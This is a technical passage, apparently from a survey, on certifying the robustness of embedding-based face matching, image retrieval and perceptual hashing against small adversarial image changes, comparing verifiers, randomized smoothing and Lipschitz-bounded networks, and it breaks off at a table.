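The other proof must show that the minimum of g is not negative. Because g is concave, it reaches its minimum over a polytope at a corner, but a descent method may end at the wrong corner. A box around a 512-dimensional embedding has 2⁵¹² corners. Some shapes allow faster methods, but the general problem is NP-hard. The bound ‖z‖ ≥ u·z does not help here because the verifier needs an upper bound on ‖z‖.

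The simplest replacement is to find such a bound, N, and show that o·z ≥ τN throughout the ball. This is valid but crude. In the example it certifies only up to ε ≈ 0.04, because it combines the smallest o·z with the largest ‖z‖, which occur at different inputs.

It is better to split z into a part along o and a remainder w at right angles to it. Then ‖z‖² = (o·z)² + ‖w‖², and the condition becomes

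‖w‖ ≤ κ(o·z), with κ = √(1 − τ²)/τ

For τ = 0.9, κ is about 0.484. If the embedding is close to the anchor, w is short, so an error in its bound has less effect. This form certifies up to 0.15 even with plain intervals.

Another option is to fit a region with flat sides inside the cone. Choose directions e₁, e₂ and so on at right angles to o and to each other, and give each a width rᵢ, so that the squares of the widths add up to at most κ². The match is safe if, for every i,

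(rᵢo + eᵢ)·z ≥ 0 and (rᵢo − eᵢ)·z ≥ 0

with o·z > 0. These are half-space tests again. In two dimensions there is only one direction eᵢ and the "cone" is a wedge, so two tests describe it exactly. A 512-dimensional embedding needs 1,022 tests, and most of the cone is left out. With equal widths and the LFW threshold, the flat-sided region reaches less than 9 degrees from o along each eᵢ, compared with 74 for the cone. Unequal widths help if the attacker can move the embedding far in only a few directions.

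The third replacement adds a variable s for the length of z to the quadratic program, as for anchors of different lengths:

minimise o·z − τs

subject to s ≥ 0, s² = z·z, and the constraints that describe the network and the ball

This is exact, but Shor's relaxation again lets the attacker use a mixture of inputs, whose average squared length can be greater than the square of the average vector's length. The relaxed s can then be too large, which makes the bound too low. This doesn't loosen the bound in the example, because the worst input is a corner of the ball, and a mixture can average to a corner only if every input in it is that corner.

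| Method | Certifies acceptance up to |
|---|---|
| Separate bounds on o·z and ‖z‖ | 0.04 |
| Separate bounds on o·z and ‖w‖ | 0.15 |
| Flat pieces with linear bounds | 0.226 (exact in two dimensions) |
| Extra variable s with Shor's relaxation | 0.226 (exact in this example) |

Nobody seems to have measured how much the last two methods lose on a real embedding model.

The difficulty remains without normalisation. Viotto and colleagues also trained unnormalised networks, which averaged 95% accuracy instead of 94% with thresholds from labelled pairs. The system then accepts a match when ‖z − o‖ is below a cut-off, so the accepted region is a ball around the anchor. Proving rejection requires finding the smallest distance, which is a convex problem after relaxation, but proving acceptance requires finding the largest, which remains non-convex.

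### When both photos can change

So far the anchor has been a constant. If the attacker can also alter the reference photo, as with the ballot marks that MarkMatch compares, the anchor is the output z′ of a second run of the network. The system accepts if

z·z′ ≥ τ‖z‖‖z′‖

The left side is now a sum of products of two changing numbers. Even at τ = 0, where the lengths drop out, the condition is no longer a half-space test. The earlier argument about rejection also fails, because such a product is neither concave nor convex.

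In the example, let õ be the embedding of a second photo, x′ = (3.5, −0.5), for which the network gives z′ = (3, 4). An impostor who can alter only the first photo needs a radius of 0.274 to pass as its owner, but 0.175 is enough if both photos can change.

A standard way to relax a product is to enclose it between planes. If z₁ lies between l and u, and z₁′ between l′ and u′, then

z₁z₁′ ≥ l′z₁ + lz₁′ − ll′

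and three similar inequalities complete the enclosure. The lower bound can be off by up to (u − l)(u′ − l′)/4. In a 512-dimensional vector of length 1, a typical entry has a size of about 0.044. If every entry of both vectors can vary over an interval of width 0.04, the errors could add up to 0.2, enough to swamp many decisions. There are also twice as many inputs, or 75,264 for a pair of 112 × 112 face crops, and twice as many ReLU units that might need splitting.

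Working with angles avoids the products. If the first embedding moves by at most α degrees and the second by at most β, the angle between them changes by at most α + β. A verifier can therefore treat each photo separately, with its own unchanged embedding as the anchor. A matching pair is safe if its original angle plus (α + β) stays within the cone, and a non-matching pair is safe if its original angle minus (α + β) stays outside it. But showing that an embedding stays within α degrees of where it started is an acceptance proof, so both photos need the harder kind of proof, even when the goal is to reject an impostor. The method is also conservative, because α and β count movement in every direction, including movement that takes the embeddings further apart. In the impostor example, it certifies rejection only up to about 0.16, while the exact limit is about 0.175.

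### What the tools can express

The competition's new format, *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), can express the two-photo property. It lets users mark two copies of a network as equal, so that a verifier can share its bounds between them. With version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into one model first, which prevented this sharing and meant that the merged file was not the one in use.

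The language has addition, subtraction and multiplication, but no square roots or division. For positive τ, squaring removes the lengths. A counterexample to acceptance is any allowed pair of photos for which

z·z′ < 0 or (z·z′)² < τ²(z·z)(z′·z′)

With a fixed anchor, o replaces z′ and the last factor is 1.

α,β-CROWN, with its GenBaB extension, is the verifier that comes closest to answering such a query. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends branch and bound to products, quotients, squares and square roots, which are all the operations cosine similarity needs. Splitting a ReLU makes each piece linear, but splitting a square only narrows its interval, so the linear bounds get closer to the curve without ever matching it exactly. Halving the interval cuts the largest error of a straight-line upper bound to a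 quarter.

Shi and colleagues tested four small vision transformers, which contain all of these operations, on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255. After they removed the images that basic linear bounds could certify and those that an attack could break, 300 remained. GenBaB certified 242 of these, compared with 22 without splitting. Products of changing values were much harder in two recurrent networks, where it certified 34 of 200 images. In models for planning power plant output, the property to be verified contained squares and products of the network's outputs, much as a cosine threshold would. GenBaB proved 22 of the 23 cases, and an attack found a counterexample to the other.

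So the operator of a face matcher could attach o·z − τ‖z‖ to the end of the network and run α,β-CROWN on the result. No one seems to have published an attempt at this. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies what it calls a "Siamese network", the usual name for two networks whose outputs are compared. But its two networks are an image model and a simplified version of that model, both given the same input. The proof bounds the difference between their class scores, which is linear, so it doesn't have to handle the products or the lengths.

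### Limiting how far the embedding moves

Some published certificates do cover similarity scores, but they avoid the cone. They rely on an inequality that holds for any anchor o of length 1:

|o·z̄ − o·z̄′| ≤ ‖z̄ − z̄′‖

The similarity cannot change by more than the distance the embedding moves, so if the score is 0.1 above the threshold and the embedding moves by less than 0.1, the pair still matches.

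Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, build a network whose output never moves further than its input, which turns this into a certificate for an ℓ₂ ball. Their theorem covers changes to one of the two images, but applying it twice covers both, with the two radii added together. The length of z returns here as well. Scaling a vector to length 1 can magnify a change if the vector is shorter than 1, so the system abstains in that case. (*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, from 2022, certifies face recognition models by randomized smoothing instead.)

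The inequality makes the certificate conservative. In the small network, the score is 0.049 above the threshold, so the certificate allows the embedding to move by 0.049, but the embedding would have to move by 0.129 to lose the match. This is because most of the movement near the anchor is sideways and hardly affects the cosine.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, May 2026) gives a machine-checked version for systems that retrieve documents whose embeddings are similar enough to that of a query. The certificate contains the query, a list of rewordings, all their embeddings, and a bound R on how far any rewording's embedding lies from the query's. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, confirms that the similarity to any document changes by at most R. A decision with a margin above R is therefore the same for every rewording on the list.

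The theorem assumes that the embeddings are given as vectors of length at most 1, and its proof doesn't cover the network that produced them or its normalisation step. It also covers only a finite list of rewordings, so a wording that is not on the list has no guarantee. Listing every input cannot work for a perturbation ball, which contains far too many images.

Even the mathematics is not fully machine-checked. The code assumes two standard facts about dot products as axioms. One is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which the bound relies on. The other is that (u − v)·w = u·w − v·w, but the printed code doesn't require the lists of numbers to be equally long, and its subtraction ignores unmatched entries. If u = (1), v is empty and w = (1), the left side is 0 and the right side is 1, assuming the dot product of an empty list is 0. Lean can prove anything from a false axiom, so the code needs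 a condition on the lengths. The theorem is correct for real embeddings, which all have the same length.

Koomullil also tested whether R predicts which rewordings change search results. Across 209 short questions and two embedding models, 81% to 85% of the rewordings changed the top ten results. The predictions had an F1 score of 0.13, where 1 is perfect and the target was 0.65. This test concerned rankings rather than a fixed threshold, but it confirms that the bound is loose. For 64 longer paragraphs, fewer rewordings changed the results, but the F1 score was only slightly higher, at 0.14 to 0.15.

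## Does randomized smoothing carry over to embeddings?

Randomized smoothing carries over to embeddings in two ways. An operator can average the embeddings of many noisy copies of a photo, or take a vote over the final decisions for each copy. Both methods only require running the network, so its size and normalisation step cause no difficulty. Most published work on embeddings uses averaging, although voting can certify much larger radii.

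### A vote over noisy copies

Smoothing was developed for classifiers. The operator adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, classifies the noisy photo, and repeats this thousands of times. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If that label wins at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, then no change to the photo with an ℓ₂ length below

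σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A share of 90% gives a radius of 1.28σ, and 99% gives 2.33σ.

The formula works because moving the photo by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if δ is small compared with σ. In the worst case, all the copies with other labels lie beyond a plane perpendicular to the movement. The winning label's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which reaches one half at δ = σΦ⁻¹(p).

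Nobody can compute p exactly, so the operator takes a sample and calculates a lower bound that is wrong with some small probability α. This limits the radius even if every copy agrees. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the radius is at most 3.81σ.

Randomized smoothing scales well. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports a provable accuracy of 49% on full-resolution ImageNet at an ℓ₂ radius of 127/255, or about 0.5. That radius is still small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, it changes each value by a third of a brightness step, and Panum and colleagues attacked their models with a radius eight times as large. The noise added for smoothing is far larger, with a typical ℓ₂ length of 194 on such an image at σ = 0.5.

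### Averaging the embeddings

Pautov and colleagues replace the embedding f(x) with its average over the noise,

g(x) = E[f(x + η)], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

and match g(x) to the closest anchor. The average is usually shorter than 1, but with anchors of length 1 the half-space test still applies.

The average changes slowly as the photo changes. If the photo moves in a direction v of length 1, the rate of change of g is

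(1/σ²) E[f(x + η)(η·v)]

Since f always has length 1, this vector is no longer than E|η·v|/σ². The product η·v is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, whose average absolute value is σ√(2/π). The Lipschitz constant of g is therefore at most

L = √(2/(πσ²)) ≈ 0.80/σ

regardless of how many numbers the embedding has. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, mention an earlier result of this kind for averages of bounded vectors, so the contribution of Pautov and colleagues is mainly to connect it to the anchors. They divide the distance from g(x) to the plane midway between two anchors, γ, by L, which gives a certified radius of about 1.25σγ.

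The average also has to be estimated, and their algorithm does this in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 noisy copies and compute a confidence interval for the distance from g(x) to each anchor.
2. If the interval for the closest anchor lies entirely below the others, return its label. Otherwise draw more copies, and abstain if 500,000 are not enough.
3. Find the second-closest anchor in the same way, compute a lower bound on γ, and divide it by L.

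The squared distance from a sample average to an anchor c is too large on average, because some noise remains in the sample average. Pautov and colleagues therefore compute two independent averages, ĝ₁ and ĝ₂, and use (ĝ₁ − c)·(ĝ₂ − c), whose expected value is exactly ‖g(x) − c‖².

The experiments used a small network with 512-dimensional embeddings on CUB200-2011 (birds), CIFAR-FS and miniImageNet, with one or five example photos for each new class and 500 test images per dataset. The algorithm abstained on 1.2% to 1.6% of the bird images, 2.2% to 3.8% of CIFAR-FS and 1.9% to 3.0% of miniImageNet. On the bird images, certification took 0.04 seconds per image with 1,000 noisy copies and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

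The paper shows certified accuracy only as curves. These may be too high if the code uses the misprinted formula for γ, which doubles the radius for two anchors 0.5 apart.

A large gallery also needs a stricter confidence level. Pautov and colleagues bound the probability of choosing the wrong anchor by Kα for K classes. With 1,000 people and their default α of 0.001, that bound is 1, so it provides no guarantee. Lowering α to one in a million reduces the bound to 0.1%. Under the inequality they use, keeping the intervals the same width then takes only about 80% more copies.

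### RetrievalGuard's radius

Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, also average embeddings, but measure the margin differently. They take

d = (distance to the nearest wrong photo) − (distance to the nearest right photo)

and use the fact that the label is safe while g(x) moves by less than d/2. They also have a more precise limit on that movement. If the photo moves by δ, the average moves by at most

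2F(2Φ(δ/(2σ)) − 1)

where F is the greatest length an embedding can have. The limit levels off at 2F, as it should, since two points in a ball of radius F are never further apart than that. Setting it equal to d/2 gives the certified radius

2σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F))

For normalised embeddings, F is 1. By the triangle inequality, d is at most the distance between the right and wrong reference points, which is at most 2. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 2σΦ⁻¹(3/4), or about 1.35σ, however many noisy copies the operator draws. It reaches this limit only if the photo's embedding lies exactly on the right reference point and the nearest wrong one is directly opposite on the sphere.

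Half the difference of the distances is also a slightly wasteful margin. If D₁ and D₂ are the distances to the right and wrong anchors, c₁ and c₂, the distance to the midway plane is

γ = (D₂² − D₁²) / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖) = (D₂ − D₁)/2 × (D₁ + D₂)/‖c₁ − c₂‖

The last fraction is at least 1, again by the triangle inequality, so γ is never smaller than d/2. The two are equal when g(x) lies on the straight line between the anchors. In the small network from the earlier sections, γ is 0.141 and d/2 is 0.138.

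Wu and colleagues ran their main experiments on the eBay product photos that Panum and colleagues also used. They trained on 11,318 classes and tested on another 1,000, with a ResNet50 that produces 128-number embeddings. Certifying one photo with 100,000 noisy copies took about three minutes on a single graphics processor.

They need this many copies because of sampling error. For 128-number embeddings and a 1% chance of error, their formula subtracts 0.215 from the measured d with 10,000 copies and 0.068 with 100,000. A photo whose measured margin is smaller than the amount subtracted gets no certificate, even if its nearest neighbour is right. This happened to 14% of photos at 10,000 copies and about 4% at 100,000. Increasing the number to a million improved the certified R@1 relatively little.

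They tried values of σ from 0.1 to 1. More noise allowed larger radii but lowered R@1 at small radii, and training the network on noisy photos helped in every setting. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 1 nearly hides the picture. Even at that noise level, the cap of 1.35σ is only about a third of the ℓ₂ radius of 4 in the attacks by Panum and colleagues. A change of that size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, alters each pixel value by less than one brightness step.

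RetrievalGuard smooths the reference photos as well as the query. Smoothing takes three minutes per photo, so preparing a gallery of 1,000 photos takes 50 hours. The proof does not require smoothed reference photos, since any fixed points can serve as anchors, and Pautov and colleagues leave theirs unsmoothed.

### Smoothing a single number

A bound on how far a whole vector moves covers every direction, although only movement towards a rival's plane can change the label. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2025) instead smooths one number at a time. It uses a known theorem about any function h with values between 0 and 1. If m is the average of h over the noise, then Φ⁻¹(m) changes by at most δ/σ when the photo moves by δ. The vote is the special case in which h is always 0 or 1.

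Their h is half the distance between the noisy photo's embedding and an anchor, which is at most 1 on a unit sphere. Let a be its average for the right anchor and b its average for a rival. The right anchor then stays ahead of that rival for all changes shorter than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(b) − Φ⁻¹(a))

The theorem also works on the half-space score, although Kakizaki and colleagues do not apply it there. A noisy embedding's signed distance to the midway plane is always between −1 and 1 for anchors of length 1, so half of that distance plus one half is between 0 and 1. Its average is 1/2 + γ/2, which gives a radius of

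σΦ⁻¹(1/2 + γ/2)

This is not capped at 1.35σ. When γ = 0.9, it is 1.64σ, compared with 1.13σ from the Lipschitz constant and at most 1.20σ from RetrievalGuard's formula. When γ is small, the three values are almost the same.

Kakizaki and colleagues go beyond certifying the top match and guarantee that an item's position in the search results changes by no more than a chosen number of places. Their method runs the network on many noisy copies of each image the attacker can alter, and once on every other image. With 100,000 copies per image and 1,000 stored images, this takes 101,000 runs if the attacker can alter the query and 100,000,001 if the attacker can alter the stored images.

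They turned to smoothing because a method without randomness had failed on large images. The original version of the work, *Certified Defense for Content Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2023), certifies rankings from upper and lower bounds on distances. The 2025 paper computes these bounds by interval bound propagation, so classifier verification has been tried on embeddings, though without the half-space test. On small images such as MNIST, the method certified nothing for ordinarily trained networks, but it worked after training that tightened the bounds. On 224 × 224 photos of birds, that training collapsed and the network gave every image the same embedding.

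Part of the looseness comes from bounding each distance separately. The method compares the greatest possible distance to the right anchor with the smallest possible distance to the wrong one, even if no single embedding has both. For embeddings and anchors of length 1, the half-space test bounds the difference directly, so it never does worse with the same intervals.

### Voting on the label

Wu and colleagues write that "direct application of randomized smoothing does not work" for image retrieval, because it is unclear how to vote on embedding vectors. Pautov and colleagues call direct application challenging, because the usual proof concerns a fixed set of class probabilities.

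Randomized smoothing can take a vote over labels, though not over embeddings. Once the gallery is fixed, the system that maps a photo to a name is a classifier, which is all the smoothing theorem requires. The person in the photo need not have been in the training data, because the operator counts the votes after enrolling them. A vote can also protect R@1, the score that RetrievalGuard protects, because it depends only on the label of the nearest neighbour. The same method works for yes-or-no questions about a ranking, such as whether a certain product is among the top ten results.

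The small network shows how much this can matter. At x = (2, 1), the true ℓ₂ distance to the decision boundary is 0.316. With noise of σ = 0.1 and unlimited samples, the methods certify:

| Method | Certified ℓ₂ radius |
|---|---|
| RetrievalGuard's formula | 0.0173 |
| Plane distance divided by the Lipschitz constant | 0.0177 |
| Smoothed half-space score | 0.0178 |
| Smoothed distances | 0.0232 |
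| Vote on the label | 0.316 |

The vote is exact here because the boundary is flat wherever the noise is likely to reach, and a flat boundary is the worst case the theorem allows for. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the vote would still certify a radius of about 0.31. Raising the noise to σ = 0.2 roughly doubles the other methods' radii, but they remain much smaller than the vote's.

The difference arises because an average depends on how far the noisy embeddings are from the plane, while a vote depends only on which side they are on. Suppose their signed distances to the plane follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s. The vote's radius is then σm/s. When m is small, averaging gives about 1.25σm, so the vote is better if s is below 0.8. The distances can only range from −1 to 1, so a larger s would mean that the noise was scattering the embeddings across the whole sphere.

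Averaging can still do better than voting in unusual cases. If 45% of the noisy copies lie 0.9 inside Ana's region and 55% lie 0.1 outside it, Ana loses the vote. But the average distance is 0.35 in her favour, and the smoothed half-space score gives a certified radius of 0.45σ.

A large gallery causes a more practical problem. Noise may scatter the votes among many people who look alike, so that Ana comes first with only 40%, and the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) gives no certificate below one half. It helps to bound the runner-up's share as well. If nobody else has more than 10%, Ana's share stays ahead up to

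(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.4) − Φ⁻¹(0.1)) ≈ 0.51σ

None of these papers on retrieval and few-shot learning tests a vote on labels, so they don't show how often votes spread across many labels in a real gallery.

### Certified matches for perceptual hashes

A vote also works with the threshold rule. The operator only has to count how many noisy copies match, so the curved boundary that made acceptance hard to prove in the previous section doesn't matter.

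*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for perceptual hashes, which platforms use to recognise re-uploads of known images. A network turns each image into a short code, and two images match if their codes are similar enough (in these experiments, if at most 20% of the bits differ). An attacker tries to alter a banned image so that it no longer matches the original.

DualShield adds noise to both the stored image and the upload, compares them, and takes a majority vote on "match" or "no match". The radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p). DualShield also alters each stored image slightly before it is published, so that later copies match it more reliably. Neither step requires retraining the network.

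They tested eight hashes on 300 matching pairs each, with σ = 0.1, 5,000 noisy comparisons per certificate and α = 0.001. The average certified radius was 0.252 with the vote alone and 0.299 with the altered images. For seven of the eight hashes, the second figure is exactly 0.2993, the largest radius that 5,000 samples can give at these settings. Practically every noisy comparison was therefore a match, and the figure reflects the sample size more than the hashes. With 100,000 comparisons, the largest possible radius would be 0.381.

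One hash, C-PDQ, reached the ceiling, but it also matched 100% of unrelated image pairs. A matcher that accepts every pair cannot be evaded, so a certified radius means little without the false-match rate.

The certified radius is also small for 512 × 512-pixel images, covering a change of one brightness step in about 5,800 of the 786,432 colour values. The weakest attacks in the paper have an ℓ₂ budget of 40, more than 130 times that radius, and attackers with full access succeeded on only 0.09% of images at that budget. Most images may withstand much larger changes than the certificate guarantees, or better attacks may exist. The certificate also doesn't cover cropping or rotation. DualShield raised the share of transformed copies that escaped detection from 0.5% to 23.6% for one hash, SSCD.

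C-PDQ and C-PDNA, another of the hashes, come from CertPHash, a 2025 project that trains hashes to suit a verifier based on linear bounds. Sun and colleagues report average radii of 0.128 and 0.297 for this verifier, which uses no randomness. So classifier-style verification already works for a threshold in this case, but only after special training.

DualShield adds noise to both images, so its theorem holds for any change to the pair whose total ℓ₂ length is below the radius. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the upload, but with a radius of 0.299, each image could change by 0.21 at the same time. The same method could therefore certify one-to-one matching against an attacker who controls both photos, without relaxing any products of embeddings.

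### When the gallery changes

Averaging has an advantage when people join or leave. The limit on how far g(x) can move does not depend on the anchors, so the operator can keep the estimated average and its error bound, which take about two kilobytes for a 512-number embedding. After enrolling a new employee, she computes one more plane distance and takes the smallest of all the plane distances.

A stored vote count is less useful, because it does not show which votes would move from Ana to the newcomer. But the operator can store the noisy embeddings and recount the votes. For 100,000 copies with 512 numbers each, this takes about 205 megabytes per photo and 51 million multiplications per new anchor, with no further runs of the network. Averaging therefore mainly saves storage. A smaller advantage is that one bound on the error in g(x) holds for every future gallery at once, whereas each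 new count has its own small chance of error.

Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing also gives a guarantee about the output that doesn't involve a gallery. Instead of the average, it returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. If a ball of radius R around the original centre still holds more than half of the outputs after any allowed change to the photo, it must overlap with the new smallest ball. The centre can then move by at most 2R, or 3R with the approximation they use to find it. A few stray outputs have little effect, and the outputs need not be vectors. The experiments include a face detector's bounding boxes but not identity matching.

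For cosine distance, Kumar and Goldstein use a weaker form of the triangle inequality, which makes the bound looser. A metric learning model can avoid this by using the Euclidean distance between normalised embeddings, which ranks anchors in the same order as cosine distance.

Certifying a label with center smoothing requires a stronger condition than certifying it with a vote, though. Suppose the centre is 0.141 from the nearest plane and the operator wants to certify a radius of σ. With the paper's settings, about 87% of the noisy embeddings must lie within 0.047 of the centre, whereas a vote requires only that slightly more than 84% of them lie on the correct side of the plane.

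## Can the certificate come from the embedding's Lipschitz constant?

The embedding's Lipschitz constant can provide the certificate if the constant is proven and not too large. Averaging embeddings over noise gives a constant of about 0.80/σ, but estimating the average takes thousands of runs of the network per photo. A network that itself has a known Lipschitz constant needs only one run, but it is hard to build one without losing too much accuracy.

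### From a constant to a radius

Suppose z moves by at most L for each unit of ℓ₂ change in the photo. A change of length r then moves z by at most Lr, and the half-space score (o − õ)·z by at most ‖o − õ‖Lr. So õ cannot overtake o as long as r is below

(o − õ)·z / (L‖o − õ‖)

With a full gallery, the certified radius is the smallest of these values over all rival anchors. Without the L, the formula gives the distance from z to the plane midway between the two anchors. As with averaged embeddings, adding an employee requires computing only one more plane distance.

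In the small network, z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂), the Lipschitz constant L is √2, because the linear step multiplies every vector's length by √2 and the ReLU never increases a distance. At x = (2, 1), the score is 0.4 and the anchors are 0.894 apart, so the certified radius is 0.4/(√2 × 0.894) ≈ 0.316, which equals the true distance to the decision boundary. Real networks stretch some directions much more than others, and L has to account for the largest stretch, so the certified radius is usually smaller than the true distance.

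### The usual formula for classifiers

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz constants, gives the standard certificate for a classifier as the margin between the two highest scores, divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector.

In a metric learning model, the last layer is the gallery, so the Lipschitz constant includes the most the gallery matrix can stretch a vector. For the two anchors in the example, that maximum stretch is 1.26, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.158, half the true distance.

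The formula gets worse as the gallery grows. With 1,000 anchors in 512 dimensions, the matrix stretches some vector by at least √(1000/512) ≈ 1.4, even if the anchors are spread out perfectly. With 100,000 anchors, the factor is at least √(100,000/512) ≈ 14. The distance between two anchors never exceeds 2, regardless of the gallery's size.

*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) instead divides by the distance between the two classes' weight rows. With L = 1, this is the half-space certificate, apart from an optional bias. Earlier networks forced the last layer's rows to be at right angles to each other, which makes every pair √2 apart but also means that improving one class's row disturbs all the others. The paper keeps the rows at length 1 but lets them point in any direction. On CIFAR-100, this raised one network's ordinary accuracy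 by 4.8 points and its certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by 4.7 points.

A face gallery could not meet the old requirement, because at most 512 vectors can be at right angles to each other in 512 dimensions, and people who look alike have anchors close together.

### Why z is easier than z̄

Normalisation can magnify a change. The vectors (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01) are 0.014 apart, but after normalisation they are 1.41 apart, a hundred times as far. The magnification is about 1/‖z‖ for small changes, so a Lipschitz constant for z̄ requires a lower bound on ‖z‖ over the whole ball.

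In the small network, ‖z‖ starts at 3.16 and could fall by √2 for each unit of change in the input. A bound on z̄ that allows for this fall certifies a radius of about 0.28. The bound on z takes less work and certifies a larger radius, 0.316.

The length of z still limits the certified radius, which cannot exceed ‖z‖/L because every plane passes through the origin. Multiplying all the network's outputs by ten does not raise this limit, since it also multiplies L by ten.

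A bound on z also covers the threshold rule, including acceptance, which was the harder case for other verifiers. Suppose z lies at an angle θ from the anchor, inside an accepted cone that reaches φ from its axis. The surface of the cone is ‖z‖ sin(φ − θ) away, so the match stays accepted for all changes shorter than

‖z‖ sin(φ − θ) / L

With τ = 0.9, this gives 0.288 in the example, which is again the exact value. For a rejected match up to 90 degrees outside the cone, θ − φ replaces φ − θ. If both photos can change, each embedding turns by at most arcsin(Lr/‖z‖), and the operator adds the two angles.

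### A linear embedding

The certificate is simplest when the embedding is a matrix, z = Gx, without normalisation. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, study this case for nearest-neighbour labels. Let x⁺ be a reference input of the right class and x⁻ one of a wrong class. The shortest change that makes x⁻ as close as x⁺ has length

(‖Gx − Gx⁻‖² − ‖Gx − Gx⁺‖²) / (2‖GᵀG(x⁺ − x⁻)‖)

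if the numerator is positive. This is exact for the pair, because it uses the amount by which G stretches the relevant direction. A Lipschitz constant uses the largest stretch in any direction. If G multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the two references differ only in the second, the Lipschitz certificate is a tenth of the true distance.

With several references per class, the method pairs each wrong-class reference with the correct-class reference that gives the largest value, then takes the smallest of these values. This is the same shortcut as choosing one of Ana's anchors for each rival. For a majority vote among 11 neighbours, the method uses the sixth-largest and sixth-smallest values instead, because an attacker needs six wrong-class neighbours to win the vote.

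Wang, Liu and colleagues train G by maximising these radii directly. At each step, they pick a random nearby reference of the same class and one of another class for every training input, then adjust G to increase the radius. On USPS, a set of handwritten digits, 100 rounds took 146 seconds on an ordinary processor.

For a single nearest neighbour, they can also compute the exact radius by solving convex quadratic programs, most of which the bounds let them skip. These are the percentages of MNIST digits that an attacker with a given ℓ₂ budget can get misclassified:

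| Distance | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean | 3.3 | 11.2 | 27.4 | 52.1 |
| NCA | 2.5 | 14.0 | 45.2 | 83.9 |
| LMNN | 3.2 | 64.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Robust training | 2.4 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 45.5 |

NCA and LMNN, two established metric learning methods, improved ordinary accuracy on MNIST but made the classifier easier to attack than one using plain Euclidean distance, with no learned metric. Robust training avoided this trade-off on MNIST, though its advantage over Euclidean distance was modest.

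The bound for 11 neighbours is much looser. At a radius of 1.0, 27.6% of digits were either misclassified or could not be certified, while an attack succeeded on only 7.7%. Wang, Liu and colleagues left nonlinear embeddings to future work.

### Building a network with a constant of 1

A deep network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The product soon becomes too large to be useful. For 50 layers with a constant of 1.5 each, it is more than 600 million. The network's true constant may be far smaller, but computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two layers.

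A large margin does not show that an input is robust unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer has a constant above 1. Orthogonal matrices are popular for this because they preserve the length of every vector. A layer that shrinks vectors also satisfies the limit, but it reduces the margins and weakens the training signal for earlier layers.

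Brau and colleagues describe three ways to enforce the limit. The training loss can penalise matrices that are not orthogonal, but this only makes them approximately orthogonal. The network can also convert free parameters into an orthogonal matrix, for example by subtracting a square matrix's transpose from it and taking the matrix exponential of the result. The optimiser can also start with orthogonal matrices and take only steps that keep them orthogonal.

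The training loss also has to reward large margins. Otherwise the network may have a perfectly valid constant and certified radii close to zero.

### LipSim

LipSim, the similarity measure by Ghazanfari and colleagues, decides which of two images, x₀ or x₁, is more like a third image x. The attacker can change only x. If f is the embedding and x₁ is the closer match, their certified radius is

(difference between the two cosine distances) / ‖f(x₀) − f(x₁)‖

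For embeddings of length 1, the numerator equals (f(x₁) − f(x₀))·f(x). This is the half-space test for a gallery with two anchors, f(x₁) and f(x₀). The usual formula, applied to the two cosine distances, would divide the numerator by 2. If the anchors are 30 degrees apart, dividing by the distance between them instead gives a radius almost four times as large.

The theorem requires embeddings of length 1 from a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Ordinary normalisation can't be used because it can increase the distance between vectors. LipSim instead projects each vector onto the unit ball, which shortens vectors longer than 1 to length 1, leaves shorter ones unchanged, and never increases the distance between two vectors. Before the projection, the network adds a learned vector intended to make the output longer than 1. This always worked on NIGHT, the test dataset of human similarity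 judgements, so the system never had to abstain.

The half-space test makes both the projection and the abstention unnecessary. The decision depends only on the direction of z, and z already has a Lipschitz constant of 1 before the projection. Using the unprojected z gives the same decision and multiplies the certified radius by ‖z‖, which is at least 1 whenever LipSim does not abstain. Ghazanfari and colleagues do not report typical values of ‖z‖, so it is unclear how much larger their radii could be.

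Training has two steps. First, the network learns to imitate the embeddings of DreamSim, a similarity measure that combines three vision transformers, on ImageNet photos without labels. Some copies of the photos have altered colours, so that the network relies less on colour. The second step trains it on human judgements from NIGHT, with a loss that asks for a minimum margin between the two distances. These are the percentages of correct and certified judgements:

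| Margin in training | Correct, unchanged images | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
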